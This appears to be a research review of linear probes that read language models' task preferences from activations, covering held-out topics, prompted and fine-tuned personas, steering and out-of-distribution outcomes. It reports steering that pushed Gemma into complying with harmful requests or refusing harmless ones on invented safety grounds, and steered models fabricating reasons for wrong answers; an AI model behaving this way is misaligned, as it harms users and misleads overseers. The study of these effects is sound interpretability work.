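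Leaving topics out of training lowered the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. The squared correlation is the share of variance that the predictions account for, so the unexplained share rises from 25% to 30% for Gemma but more than doubles for Qwen, from 11% to 24%. The probe for Qwen, the larger model, is better in both tests, but its advantage is smaller on topics left out of training.

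The topics also overlap somewhat. A language model assigned each task to a topic, and a second model agreed with its main label on 88.2% of the tasks compared. Harmful requests, legal and security questions, and attempts to manipulate the model count as separate topics, so a probe trained without harmful requests can still learn from the other two.

### What a pooled correlation can hide

For the leave-one-topic-out test, Gilg and colleagues combined the predictions for all the left-out topics and computed a single correlation. A correlation like this can be high even if the probe can't rank tasks within any topic.

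Suppose half of the tasks belong to a topic with an average utility of +3 and half to one with an average of −3. Within each topic, utilities have a standard deviation of 1. Now take a score that gives each task its topic's average plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The utilities and the scores both have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. Their covariance is 9, because they have only the topic averages in common. The correlation is therefore

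9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

The same score correctly orders almost every pair of tasks from different topics but only half of the pairs from the same topic, which is no better than chance. Its overall pairwise accuracy is therefore about 75%.

More generally, let b be the share of the variance in utilities that lies between topics, and let ρ be the correlation within topics. If the probe gets the topic averages right and its scores vary as much as the utilities do, the pooled correlation is

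r = b + (1 − b)ρ

A pooled correlation of 0.834 would imply a within-topic correlation (ρ) of 0.67 if half of the variance were between topics, but only 0.17 if 80% were. Topic clearly matters a good deal to Gemma's preferences, since in the forum post it strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

The leave-one-topic-out test gives some protection against memorized topic averages, since the probe has to estimate a topic's average without any examples from it. A probe that does this well has learned something useful about comparisons between topics, but it may still be unable to predict preferences within a topic, such as which of two poems the model would rather write.

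An experiment that Gilg and colleagues ran for another purpose provides evidence on rankings within topics. They trained a series of probes on Gemma, removing each probe's direction before fitting the next, as Ying and colleagues did with truth probes. After each step, they measured the correlation separately within each of 13 left-out topics and took the mean, so differences between topic averages can't affect the result.

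Removing the first direction caused the mean correlation on left-out topics to collapse, so the first probe must have been able to rank tasks within unfamiliar topics to some extent. On familiar topics, removing more directions hardly changed performance. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the later directions carry topic-specific confounds. As in the earlier worked example with v and t, testing on familiar data can't distinguish these directions from the one that carries over to new topics. Ridge regression found that direction first in Gemma, which is reassuring, but the experiment didn't include Qwen.

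An average over topics can also hide the ones where a probe does poorly. When the forum post repeated the method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the overall correlation reached 0.915, but the probe did poorly on topics related to safety. It did better on those topics when they were left out of its training data. The post attributes this to frequent refusals, which affected 35% of harmful requests and probably made their utilities unreliable. A narrow range of utilities could also lower the correlation on these topics. If a probe's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in every topic, its correlation is 0.95 in a topic where utilities have a standard deviation of 3, but 0.45 in one where utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5.

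### How much the wording predicts

A probe could predict preferences by detecting the type of task. The forum post estimates how well this would work by fitting the same regression to activations from the base version of Gemma and to the output of a text encoder with 22 million parameters. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.82 for the chat model, 0.63 for the base model and 0.35 for the encoder. The chat model's advantage over the base model was largest for harmful requests, other safety-related topics, mathematics and coding, which post-training tends to emphasise.

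After a reader objected that such a small encoder was an unfair comparison, the author tried the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its result was close to the base model's, with a similar pattern across topics. The original gap between 0.35 and 0.82 therefore exaggerated what only the chat model's activations could provide. A good general description of the text seems to be enough for a correlation not far below 0.63, even on topics absent from training.

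Gilg and colleagues used the larger encoder as their baseline in the paper. The activation probes beat it on correlation and pairwise accuracy for both Gemma and Qwen, and their lead grew when topics were held out. This is what we would expect if the activations contain a valuation that a description of the text lacks. However, the baseline is not purely descriptive, because it was trained on the same utilities as the activation probes and may have learned features of the text embedding that are themselves partly evaluative.

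The gap between the chat and base models might also arise because post-training teaches a model to collect information about the whole request at the boundary between turns, where a probe can read it more easily. The post's author took the chat model's activations at that boundary, on the token that opens the model's turn, but took the base model's activations on the final token of the task. The author accepted that it would be hard to tell from this comparison whether the probe was picking up a better summary of the task or the model's own preferences.

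One suggestion from the discussion was to train a probe on model A's activations to predict model B's preferences. If A's activations contain A's own valuations, they should predict A's preferences better than B's activations can, and vice versa. But the models' preferences may not differ enough for this test to work. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities become more similar as models become more capable, so a probe could predict B's preferences well while reading A's.

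### Prompted likes and dislikes

A more direct way to test whether a probe measures the model's preferences or only the task's content is to keep the task the same and change what the model prefers. For example, a probe that only detects cheese should give a question about cheese the same score whether or not the model likes cheese.

The experiment in the forum post covered eight subjects, including cheese, cats and gardening. For each subject, one system prompt told the model that it loved the subject, and another told the model that it disliked the subject. For every task, the author compared the change in how often the model chose the task with the change in the task's probe score. The correlation was 0.95 for tasks about the subject named in the prompt and 0.65 for all tasks.

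Like other pooled correlations, the figure of 0.95 could be high even if the probe got only the direction of each change right, because the prompts push some tasks sharply up and others sharply down. A harder test used new utilities fitted to the model's choices under each prompt. These utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with the default utilities, but the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.63 when applied to activations recorded under the same prompts. Its pairwise accuracy was 66%, compared with 77% for the default assistant.

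Further prompts set two preferences against each other. The model might be told that it hates cheese and then given a maths problem about cheese, or told that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious. For the tasks these prompts targeted, changes in the probe's score again correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.86 when the prompt named one preference and 0.88 when it named two opposing ones.

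In their most delicate test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was either fascinated by a subject or found it dull. They then compared probe scores on 50 tasks between the two versions. The task about that subject showed the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, where both misses involved the same maths problem.

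Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe would not respond to such an edit. That is true of a probe that responds only to the task, but the activations also reflect the biography. Both versions of the biography name the subject, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result, although the positive or negative tone of the sentence might. However, a representation that combines "fascinated by" with the right task is already close to a valuation in that setting. It is still unclear whether the model uses this representation when it chooses.

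### Harmful, true and partisan text

Gilg and colleagues measured the reversal under an evil character, mentioned earlier, using about 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless rewrites of such prompts. When they placed text in Gemma's assistant turn and read the probe at the end of it, the average harmful item scored 4.52 standard deviations below the average harmless one. When a prompt told the model that it was a sadist named Damien Kross, harmful items instead scored 1.15 standard deviations above harmless ones.

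This reversal was complete only at that position on Gemma. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil character, but harmful items still scored below harmless ones. Someone who applied the probe to a user's request, as is usual, would conclude that the evil character still preferred harmless tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' truth probes also reversed on text in the assistant's turn.

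The preference probe also separates true statements from false ones, though its training data contained only tasks. Gilg and colleagues used about 500 true and 500 false claims that both models could reliably judge. True claims scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on Gemma and 1.27 higher on Qwen. If scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. This result fits the valence-assent axis that Lu and colleagues found, along which models represent both what is good and what is true.

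When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the gap changed from +1.9 to −1.84 at the end of the user's message. It also reversed in the assistant's turn, while the shifts on Qwen were smaller. The probe might be measuring how well a claim suits the character, or whether the character would endorse it, since a probe that had only learned to recognise truth shouldn't behave this way. Nobody has asked the models to choose between these claims, so there are no utilities for checking whether either reversal matches a preference.

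The pattern was different for political statements. Telling Qwen that it was a Democrat or a Republican cleanly reversed which side's statements scored higher, while Gemma's scores shifted strongly under the Democratic prompt and hardly at all under the Republican one. The text encoder was about as good as the activation probe at separating true from false claims and partisan positions in their default form. It was better than the probe at separating harmful from harmless prompts at the end of the user's message. But the encoder couldn't match the size of the probe's change when the persona changed, most clearly in the harm reversal on Gemma.

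### From one persona to another

To test transfer more systematically, Gilg and colleagues tried 15 characters on Gemma and chose six with distinct preferences. Besides the sadist, these were a mathematician, a strategist who wants influence, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Among these six and the default assistant, no two had utilities that correlated above 0.51. For each persona, they fitted new utilities and recorded new activations. They then tested how well a probe trained on one persona worked on all the others.

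The baseline was the correlation between the training persona's utilities and the other persona's, without any probe. For the default assistant and the evil character, this correlation was −0.146. When the assistant's probe was applied to activations recorded under the evil prompt, its predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil character's utilities. Probes beat the baseline for all 42 ordered pairs of personas, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

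These results show that the activations carry some information about the new persona's preferences that the old probe can detect. But a correlation of 0.243 is too low for the probe to be much use for measuring those preferences, since its predictions account for only about 6% of the variance in the evil character's utilities.

Probes also kept a strong bias towards the persona they were trained on. Excluding the default assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested and 0.67 with those of the persona used for training. For example, the mathematician's probe applied to the slacker would probably give scores closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the slacker's.

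A probe's accuracy on its own persona was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on other personas. Of all the probes, the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's showed the opposite pattern. The slacker's prompt favours short, easy tasks, which a probe may be able to recognise from the request without any general representation of value. The contrarian prefers whatever seems unusual, which might be harder to predict from topic or length.

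The table collects the results for individual characters. The forum post supplies the first five rows, and Gilg and colleagues the others.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | How the tested persona was created | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Gemma | Practical Midwesterner | Prompt | 0.74 |
| Default Gemma | Devotee of beauty | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Default Gemma | Villain | Prompt | 0.38 |
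| Default Gemma | Sadist | Prompt | −0.16 |
| Villain on Gemma | Sadist | Prompt | 0.68 |
| Default Gemma | Evil character | Prompt | 0.243 |
| Default Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned version | Further training | 0.25 |
| Default Qwen | Sadist | Further training | −0.10 |
| Sadist on Qwen | Default assistant | No persona prompt | 0.05 |

The post's sadist and the paper's evil character are both Damien Kross, with very similar descriptions, yet the correlation was −0.16 in the post and 0.243 in the paper. Between the two stages, the researchers changed the set of tasks, read activations at the token that closes the user's turn instead of the one that opens the model's, and used a neighbouring layer. No experiment isolates the effect of each change. If such details can change the sign of a weak correlation, neither figure is strong evidence about evil personas in general.

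The probe trained on the villain did much better on the sadist, at 0.68. The forum post presents this as evidence of shared evaluative structure. But the two characters have similar tastes, so a probe that had only learned to give harmful requests a high score would work for both.

Training a probe on several personas makes topic a less useful shortcut for predicting value. In the worked example with value v and topic t, if v = t for the default assistant and v = −t for an evil character, any weight on t that improves predictions for one persona worsens them for the other. In the experiment, with the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a persona absent from training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.67 with three and 0.71 with four.

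### Can a probe follow personas but fail on topics?

Gilg and colleagues took the first two directions from their experiment that removed one direction after another, and applied both, without refitting, to activations recorded under about 20 new persona prompts. The median correlation with the new utilities was 0.58 for the first direction and 0.55 for the second. This complicates the persona tests, because they report that only the first direction generalises across topics.

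A probe's ability to follow a change of persona therefore seems to be separate from its ability to rank tasks from an unfamiliar topic. A probe along the second direction would pass many persona tests, which a researcher might take as proof that it measures value, but it would still fail on a new topic. A direction may also work on all the default assistant's topics and still be biased under another persona.

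Comparing the probes' weight vectors doesn't show how much the personas share. Probes trained on different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31, but Gilg and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes read different features. Ordinary cosine similarity was also a poor guide to transfer between truth probes.

### Personas created by training

Further training can also create a persona. Gilg and colleagues first tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to take on traits such as sarcasm, poeticism or lovingness. They found that the original model's probe beat the baseline of the original utilities for all 11 characters, at least when they used the best layer for each. For a twelfth version, trained to be misaligned, the baseline was −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25.

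A version of Qwen trained on 1,485 examples to act as a sadist chose the harmful option in 78% of the relevant comparisons, and its ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the default assistant's. The probe trained on the default assistant had almost no correlation with the sadist's preferences (−0.10), and a probe trained on the sadist had almost none with the default assistant's (0.05). The sadist's probe reached 0.71 on the sadist's own held-out tasks, so these preferences were still readable from the activations, but along a direction that the default assistant's probe didn't use.

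One training recipe on one model can't show whether training always has this effect. The Llama characters were mostly benign, and their training may have changed the network less. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that a small model may represent the preferences of different personas along shared directions, while a large one has the capacity to represent them separately. If so, results on Gemma would overstate how well probes transfer between personas in larger models. Testing prompted personas on Qwen with the same seven-by-seven design would help separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

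### Steering task choices

All the results so far are correlations, and a model could represent how attractive a task is without using that information to choose. Both stages of the project tested for an effect on choice by showing the model two tasks, adding the probe's direction to the activations at the words of one, and subtracting it at the words of the other.

In the forum post, this changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points in pairs where the model didn't always pick the same task. Random directions had no effect on average. The post describes the evidence for a causal role as weak.

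The paper reports much stronger control than the post. Gilg and colleagues measured the swing, the probability of choosing a task when steering favours it minus the probability when steering opposes it. On Gemma the swing reached 0.94 out of a possible 1. The assistant's direction also controlled choices under every prompted persona they tested, including the evil one. They steered at layer 23, whereas the post had trained its probe at layer 31. Steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 in their sweep, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement. They selected the layer on pairs that overlapped slightly with the test pairs, and extended the range of steering strengths after seeing results, but neither choice could plausibly account for an effect this large.

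Copying activations between prompts helps explain why the best layer for steering is earlier than the best layer for reading. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders, then replaced the activation at the end of the user's message in one run with the corresponding activation from the other. Replacing it at a single layer between 28 and 34 flipped more than half of the choices. Replacing it before layer 25 or from layer 35 onwards flipped almost none. Apparently the model evaluates each task at the words that describe it in earlier layers, then stores its choice at the end of the message.

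The marker at the end of the message partly stores the position of the chosen task. In a sample where the basic swap flipped 84% of choices, the swap still flipped 31% when the second prompt contained two entirely different tasks, as if the copied activation meant "take the second one". The rest of the effect depended on the preferred task being available. The marker can therefore hold a valuation, a choice of task and a choice of position, at least when the prompt offers two options.

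Deleting the probe's direction at every token, even at layer 23, left Gemma's choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's choice depends on many directions at once, so removing this one changes little. That would explain the first result, but it is odd that deleting a random direction out of 5,376 dimensions should have a larger effect. Pushing activations along the probe's direction is enough to change Gemma's choices, but the direction seems unnecessary for the choices Gemma ordinarily makes.

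Steering failed almost completely on Qwen. The swing was only 0.06 at the layer where the probe was most accurate (a correlation of 0.946), and it was no larger at five other layers. Making the steering up to 40 times stronger raised the swing to at most 0.17, with no steady trend.

Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Steering along a single direction is known to be less effective in such models, so the failure may be due more to the method than to how Qwen chooses. Alternatively, the probe may detect a feature that correlates with Qwen's preferences but doesn't influence them. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks and can't distinguish between these explanations.

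## What a probe score says about an option type absent from training

In an invented example, researchers fit a preference probe on a model's choices among chat tasks such as maths problems, short stories and harmful requests. They scale the utilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probe works well on held-out tasks. Maths problems score 1.0 on average and harmful requests −1.8. They then apply the probe to descriptions of events in the world. "A small town opens a free public library" scores 1.4, and "A flood destroys a small town's only library" scores −0.6.

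The probe's accuracy on tasks supports the conclusion that the model values the library's opening, and values it more than solving a maths problem, only if several other things are true. The probe must predict task choices by detecting a valuation, and not something that merely accompanies one. The model must have a valuation of the library's opening, and its activations must represent that valuation along the probe's direction. The comparison with maths also requires outcomes and tasks to share one scale. We could not tell from the score if any of these assumptions were false.

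### Three explanations for a score

The model's valuation of outcomes may lie along the fitted direction or elsewhere in the activations, or the model may have no settled valuation. If researchers can collect choices between outcomes and fit a second probe on them, the results would differ depending on which of these is true.

| Explanation | Choices between outcomes | Probe fitted on tasks | Probe refitted on outcomes |
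|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation on the fitted direction | Consistent | Predicts the choices | Predicts the choices |
| Valuation stored elsewhere | Consistent | Predicts them poorly | Predicts the choices |
| No settled valuation | Vary with wording and order | Has no stable ranking to predict | At best predicts effects of wording |

The second possibility can happen. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to act as a sadist, a new probe could predict the sadist's preferences, but the default assistant's probe could not. A new type of option might cause the same problem without further training the model, if the model values outcomes using a feature that stayed constant across the chat tasks, like u in the earlier worked example.

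If the model has no settled valuation of the outcomes, its choices might depend on which one comes first, or form cycles. The probe's score could still be steady. For example, the library sentence might always score 1.4 because it resembles requests for pleasant stories, which the model prefers to write.

Real results could fail to fit the table neatly. A model might form a valuation only when it has to choose, so that its choices are consistent but no probe can predict them from the activations for a single outcome. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for tasks, since Gilg and colleagues recorded activations for one task at a time and still predicted choices well. The same may not be true of outcomes, because a model rarely has to choose between them.

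### How far success on tasks extends

The best reason to trust the library score is that the preference probe has passed tests that a simple topic detector would fail, both on topics held out of training and under prompts that changed the model's preferences.

However, the left-out topics still consisted of messages to an assistant. The model could reply to each one, and the utilities measured which reply it would rather write. A library opening isn't a request, so the model has no reply to write. The prompted changes don't test this case either, because they altered how much the model valued a task but kept tasks as the options. Gilg and colleagues also found a direction that followed new personas well but failed on new topics, so success at one kind of change is weak evidence about the other.

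The training data may also not fully determine the probe's direction. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical imaging and language processing, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble practical use.

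D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves the fit to the training data. In one case they cite, a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the labels, so any classifier that fitted the data as well as possible would have used it. With underspecification, a good predictor fits the training data as well as a bad one.

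Ridge regression always returns the same probe from the same data and settings, so the random seed doesn't matter here, but the probe still depends on the tasks, layer, token and penalty that researchers choose. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes for toxic comments, each trained on a different 500 examples from one dataset, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The ordinary cosine probably makes the probes' scores seem more different than they are, for the reasons given earlier.

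Gilg and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of tasks by dropping one of their five sources at a time and refitting both the utilities and the probe. The utilities of the remaining tasks barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.931. The probe's direction changed more. Its cosine with the original was 0.959 without one set of harmful requests, but 0.705 without Alpaca's simple instructions. Because they made these comparisons on the remaining tasks, the experiment doesn't show how well each probe would have ranked tasks from the missing source. Still, dropping one source of ordinary requests changed the direction noticeably, and real-world outcomes differ from all five sources.

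### Does a high score mean approval or agreement?

The preference probe also scores true statements above false ones, which suggests another explanation for the library's score of 1.4. Towns do open libraries, so the probe may be detecting that the model agrees with the sentence.

A third possible explanation for the results on true and false statements is that the probe measured how comfortable the model was saying them. In one version of the test, Gilg and colleagues asked the model to say the statement. Saying something false is itself a task, and an honest assistant might prefer not to do it. The scores reversed when the model played a compulsive liar, which also fits, because a liar would rather say false things. In the other version, the statement appeared as the model's own answer to a question, so the probe might have been measuring whether the answer suited the speaker. Under this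 explanation, a high score for the library sentence would show only that the model is comfortable saying it.

The valence-assent axis that Lu and colleagues found could make the library score more or less trustworthy. They liken the axis to the "common currency" theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain compares different rewards by converting them to a single scale. If language models do something similar, a probe fitted on tasks might well work on outcomes. But the axis also represents agreement with factual claims, so a sentence could score high on it without the model valuing what the sentence describes.

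Steering along this axis affects judgements of fact as well as value. Lu and colleagues asked the model to reason before answering questions with known answers, and steered it towards the wrong ones. It often produced made-up reasons to match. It wrote that "i" comes before "h" to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. A direction can therefore control what a model endorses without being specific to what it values. Gilg and colleagues fitted their direction on choices between tasks, so it may depend less on agreement than Lu and colleagues' axis, but its response to true statements shows that it is not fully separate from agreement.

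Researchers could measure the overlap by varying truth and value independently. The scores below are invented.

| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Smallpox has been eradicated": 1.9 | "Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people": 0.5 |
| False | "Malaria has been eradicated": 0.1 | "Malaria killed half of Europe last year": −1.3 |

True statements score 1.8 higher than false ones on average, and welcome statements score 1.4 higher than unwelcome ones. A probe like this responds to both properties, but more to truth. It might give "Every town in the world opens a free public library" a lower score than the sentence about one town, because the larger benefit is less plausible. A real test would need many statements for each combination of true or false and welcome or unwelcome. It could also use phrases such as "the opening of a free public library", which are neither true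 nor false, though the model might still represent how likely the event is.

### Checking a score without real choices

The model's choices could settle much of this, but it can't choose whether the library opens. When it picks one of two tasks, it can then do that task, whereas picking one of two events doesn't make that event happen.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a similar problem for beliefs. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a bet that pays a dollar if the first is true and one that pays a dollar if the second is. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. This doesn't fully avoid the problem for preferences,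 because a preference probe gets its meaning from choices. To measure how much the model values the library, researchers would have to rely on a probe they have checked only on tasks.

Hypothetical choices are arguably still choices. Mazeika and colleagues used them to fit utilities for hundreds of outcomes, and large models answered consistently enough for the utilities to predict their answers well. Researchers could do the same with library openings and floods. If a probe trained only on tasks predicted the answers, that would be substantial evidence for the probe, because it would have learned only from choices with consequences.

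But hypothetical answers only show what a model says it would prefer, and it may say whatever seems fitting for an assistant. Eleos found that Claude Mythos Preview's reports only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks, which is a reason for caution. The probe might also agree with the answers for a bad reason, such as detecting which outcomes people usually approve of. If the two disagree, the probe may have failed or the answers may be a poor guide, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If the answers are the standard for judging the probe, its only advantage over asking the model is speed.

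Researchers could use tasks to compare the probe with the model's hypothetical answers. For a type of task left out of the probe's training, they could ask the model which of two tasks it would prefer, and separately let it choose one and do it. Some answers would conflict with the real choices. If the probe mostly predicted the real choice in those cases, that would be some reason to trust it over hypothetical answers about libraries too.

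Experimenters can also make some outcomes real. For example, they could let a model decide whether a small donation goes to a library or to flood relief, and then make the donation. If the model believed the offer, this would provide a few labels from choices with real consequences. It wouldn't help with outcomes that are too large, distant or harmful to arrange.

### What would count as a representation of value

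Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that something inside a model represents belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result. It should be uniform, meaning that one method of reading it works across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its outputs.

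The standards carry over to preferences if accuracy means predicting choices. The preference probe predicts choices well, but only for tasks. Truth probes have a similar limit, since researchers can test them only on settled questions. Uniformity would justify extending a probe to open questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. But researchers would first need evidence of uniformity, and Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against it for truth.

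They treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth in different ways for different subjects, and better methods might one day read all of them. Similarly, if the task probe fails on outcomes, the model may still have preferences between outcomes, which a different method could find.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* set out the three conditions that Levinstein and Herrmann adopted in their earlier work on truth probes: information, use and the possibility of error. Harding argues that an activation carries information only as one of a range of activations, and only relative to some way of decoding them. The score of 1.4 is therefore informative only if the library sentence belongs to a range of inputs on which the probe is known to work. The researchers have established such a range only for tasks.

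Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error is necessary for representation. Harding includes it because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar conditions on information and use but leaves this one out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The condition is hard to apply to preferences in any case. A model that represents Chicago as being in Canada is wrong about Chicago, but no comparable fact would make its valuation of a library wrong.

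### Left-out types at increasing distances

Even without choices about the library, researchers can look for signs that the probe is unreliable. One way is to extend the leave-one-topic-out test. In the invented example, they leave one type of option out of training at a time, each less like a familiar chat task than the last, and measure how well the probe ranks options within that type.

| Type left out of training | Correlation within the type |
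|---|---|
| Coding questions | 0.78 |
| All harmful and safety-related requests | 0.66 |
| Long jobs that require using software | 0.51 |
| Results of a conversation, such as "The user leaves with a working program" | 0.29 |

The last type is the most useful because it consists of outcomes the model can bring about with its reply. The steady decline suggests the probe would do poorly on the library. This check can expose a probe that depends on features of familiar requests.

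It can't rule out a sudden failure at the final step. If all four correlations had been about 0.75, the library score would be more credible, but the model might still represent outcomes beyond its control along another direction. The order of the types is also a matter of judgement. A harmful request resembles a coding question in format but not in how the model values it, and it isn't obvious whether format or value affects a probe more.

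### Competing probes and distance from the training data

Another check is to fit several probes that do equally well on tasks and compare their scores for the library. This is useful because the later directions that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma worked well on familiar tasks but not on topics left out of training.

Such probes can't disagree very much on familiar tasks. If two scores each correlate with the same utilities at r, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. For r = 0.867, the Gemma probe's correlation on held-out tasks, the minimum is 0.50, even if the two directions are at right angles. There is no such minimum on a new type of option, and the two probes might rank those options in opposite orders.

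For linear probes, it is possible to calculate how much they could disagree. Let z be a new activation minus the training average, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training activations. The Mahalanobis distance of the new activation is

D = √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

This measures how far z is from the average, counting a step as longer if it goes in a direction along which the training activations varied little. Changing the probe's weights by δ raises its mean squared error on the training data by δᵀΣδ above the minimum, and changes the new score by δ·z. If we allow every probe whose error is within ε of the minimum, the possible scores are

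best probe's score ± D√ε

Suppose the best probe in the invented example has an error of 0.25 and we accept any probe with an error up to 0.26, so √ε = 0.1. If the training activations vary in about 100 dimensions, a typical task has a D of about 10, and its score could differ by up to 1 in either direction. The library sentence has a D of 25, so its score could be anywhere from −1.1 to 3.9, and the training data don't determine whether it is positive. If the sentence also activated a feature that never varied in training, D would be infinite and any score would be possible.

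The training data constrain the order of the two outcomes more tightly than their individual scores. Both sentences describe events rather than tasks, and this shared difference may account for much of their distance from the training data. It cancels when we subtract one activation from the other. If the difference between the activations has a length of only 12 on the same measure, the gap between their scores is 2.0 ± 1.2, and every probe that fits the tasks about equally well ranks the library above the flood.

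Disagreement between probes can reveal underspecification but not a structural failure. If the model always agrees to requests it likes, and its activations show agreement more clearly than liking, all the good probes may rely on the model's agreement and give the library similar scores. In some settings, consistency between predictors is a good guide to their accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement among image classifiers predicted how well they would do on two unfamiliar datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But probes that read the same activations and learn from the same utilities could easily share a mistake.

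Distance alone can also mislead. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. A language model's activations contain far more information than a small classifier's features, so they would probably distinguish an event from a request. The opposite error is more likely here, because activations can be far from the training data in ways that don't affect value. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose relevant components, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, components that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

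D therefore doesn't show whether the library score is right. It might be large for a reason as minor as the sentence ending in a full stop instead of a question mark. It might be small because a request for a story about a new library produces a similar activation, and the probe would then be estimating how much the model likes writing that story.

### Rewording the outcome

If a score measures how the model values an event, different descriptions of the event should get similar scores. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of test a contrastive evaluation, because it compares matched versions of one input instead of averages over a dataset. In the invented example, "A free public library opens in a small town" scores 1.3, but "People in a small town can now borrow books for free" scores 0.2. The event is nearly the same, yet the score falls by more than half the gap between the library and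 the flood, so wording must account for much of the 1.4.

Some rewordings change the option. "Help a small town open a free public library" looks more like the training data, but it describes a task, and the model might like planning a library without caring whether it opens. A rewording can also make a valuation harder to read from the activations, as happened with altered true and false statements, so a lower score doesn't always mean the original score was wrong. And if the probe is detecting agreement, all the true-sounding versions may get similar scores, which would make the probe look reliable when it isn't.

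### Comparing with other sources of the score

The researchers can also fit a text-encoder baseline on the same tasks and apply it to 200 outcomes. If its scores correlate with the activation probe's scores at 0.5 on tasks but at 0.9 on outcomes, the probe adds little to the baseline on outcomes, perhaps because its scores there reflect general associations with pleasant and unpleasant words.

The scores could still be right despite this result, since the model may well have ordinary preferences about libraries and floods that a good description would be enough to predict. A low correlation would be no easier to interpret, because without the model's choices to compare against, the researchers can't tell which probe is closer to its preferences.

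A stricter baseline uses the activations of other language models, which also contain detailed information about the text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies this baseline to probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On questions where models differ, a model's own activations gave an AUROC between 0.011 lower and 0.034 higher than the best result from another model's activations. Most of the information such probes use is evidently available to any capable model given the question. To apply this baseline to preferences, researchers would need to focus on outcomes that two models value differently, which they can identify only by asking the models to choose.

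### Steering choices between outcomes

The researchers could also ask the model which event it would prefer while adding the probe's direction to the activations at the words describing the flood. If the model then chooses the flood more often, the direction can influence its answers about outcomes, which would count against the idea that it matters only for tasks. This wouldn't show that the model normally represents the library's value along that direction, since a large enough addition may affect a choice that normally depends on something else.

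Steering along the direction also affects behavior other than choices. In Gilg and colleagues' tests, strong positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Equally strong negative steering made it refuse some harmless requests and cite made-up safety concerns as the reason. A change in its answers about floods could therefore come from a general change in how readily the model endorses things.

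When steering has no effect, the steering method may be the reason. Steering barely changed Qwen's choices, even though the probe predicted them very well. The effect also depends on where steering is applied and what type of answer the model gives. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes earlier experiments in which steering at the words of a task changed how often Gemma chose it but had no noticeable effect on how Gemma rated it. Steering at the start of Gemma's reply changed the ratings in two of three formats.

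By Harding's standard, removing the direction tests whether the model uses it only if the removal reduces the information available to every plausible decoder, not just one probe. Removing the preference direction left Gemma's choices almost unchanged, but other directions still predicted its utilities on familiar tasks, so the result doesn't show that the information was irrelevant. A fuller test on outcomes would remove every direction that predicts choices between them, and finding those directions would again require labels.

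### Comparing outcomes with tasks

Even if the library reliably outranks the flood, its score of 1.4 may not be comparable with the maths average of 1.0. The probe was trained only on choices between two tasks, which determine the differences between tasks but not where outcomes belong on that scale. If describing an event adds the same amount to every outcome's score, only comparisons between outcomes and tasks are affected.

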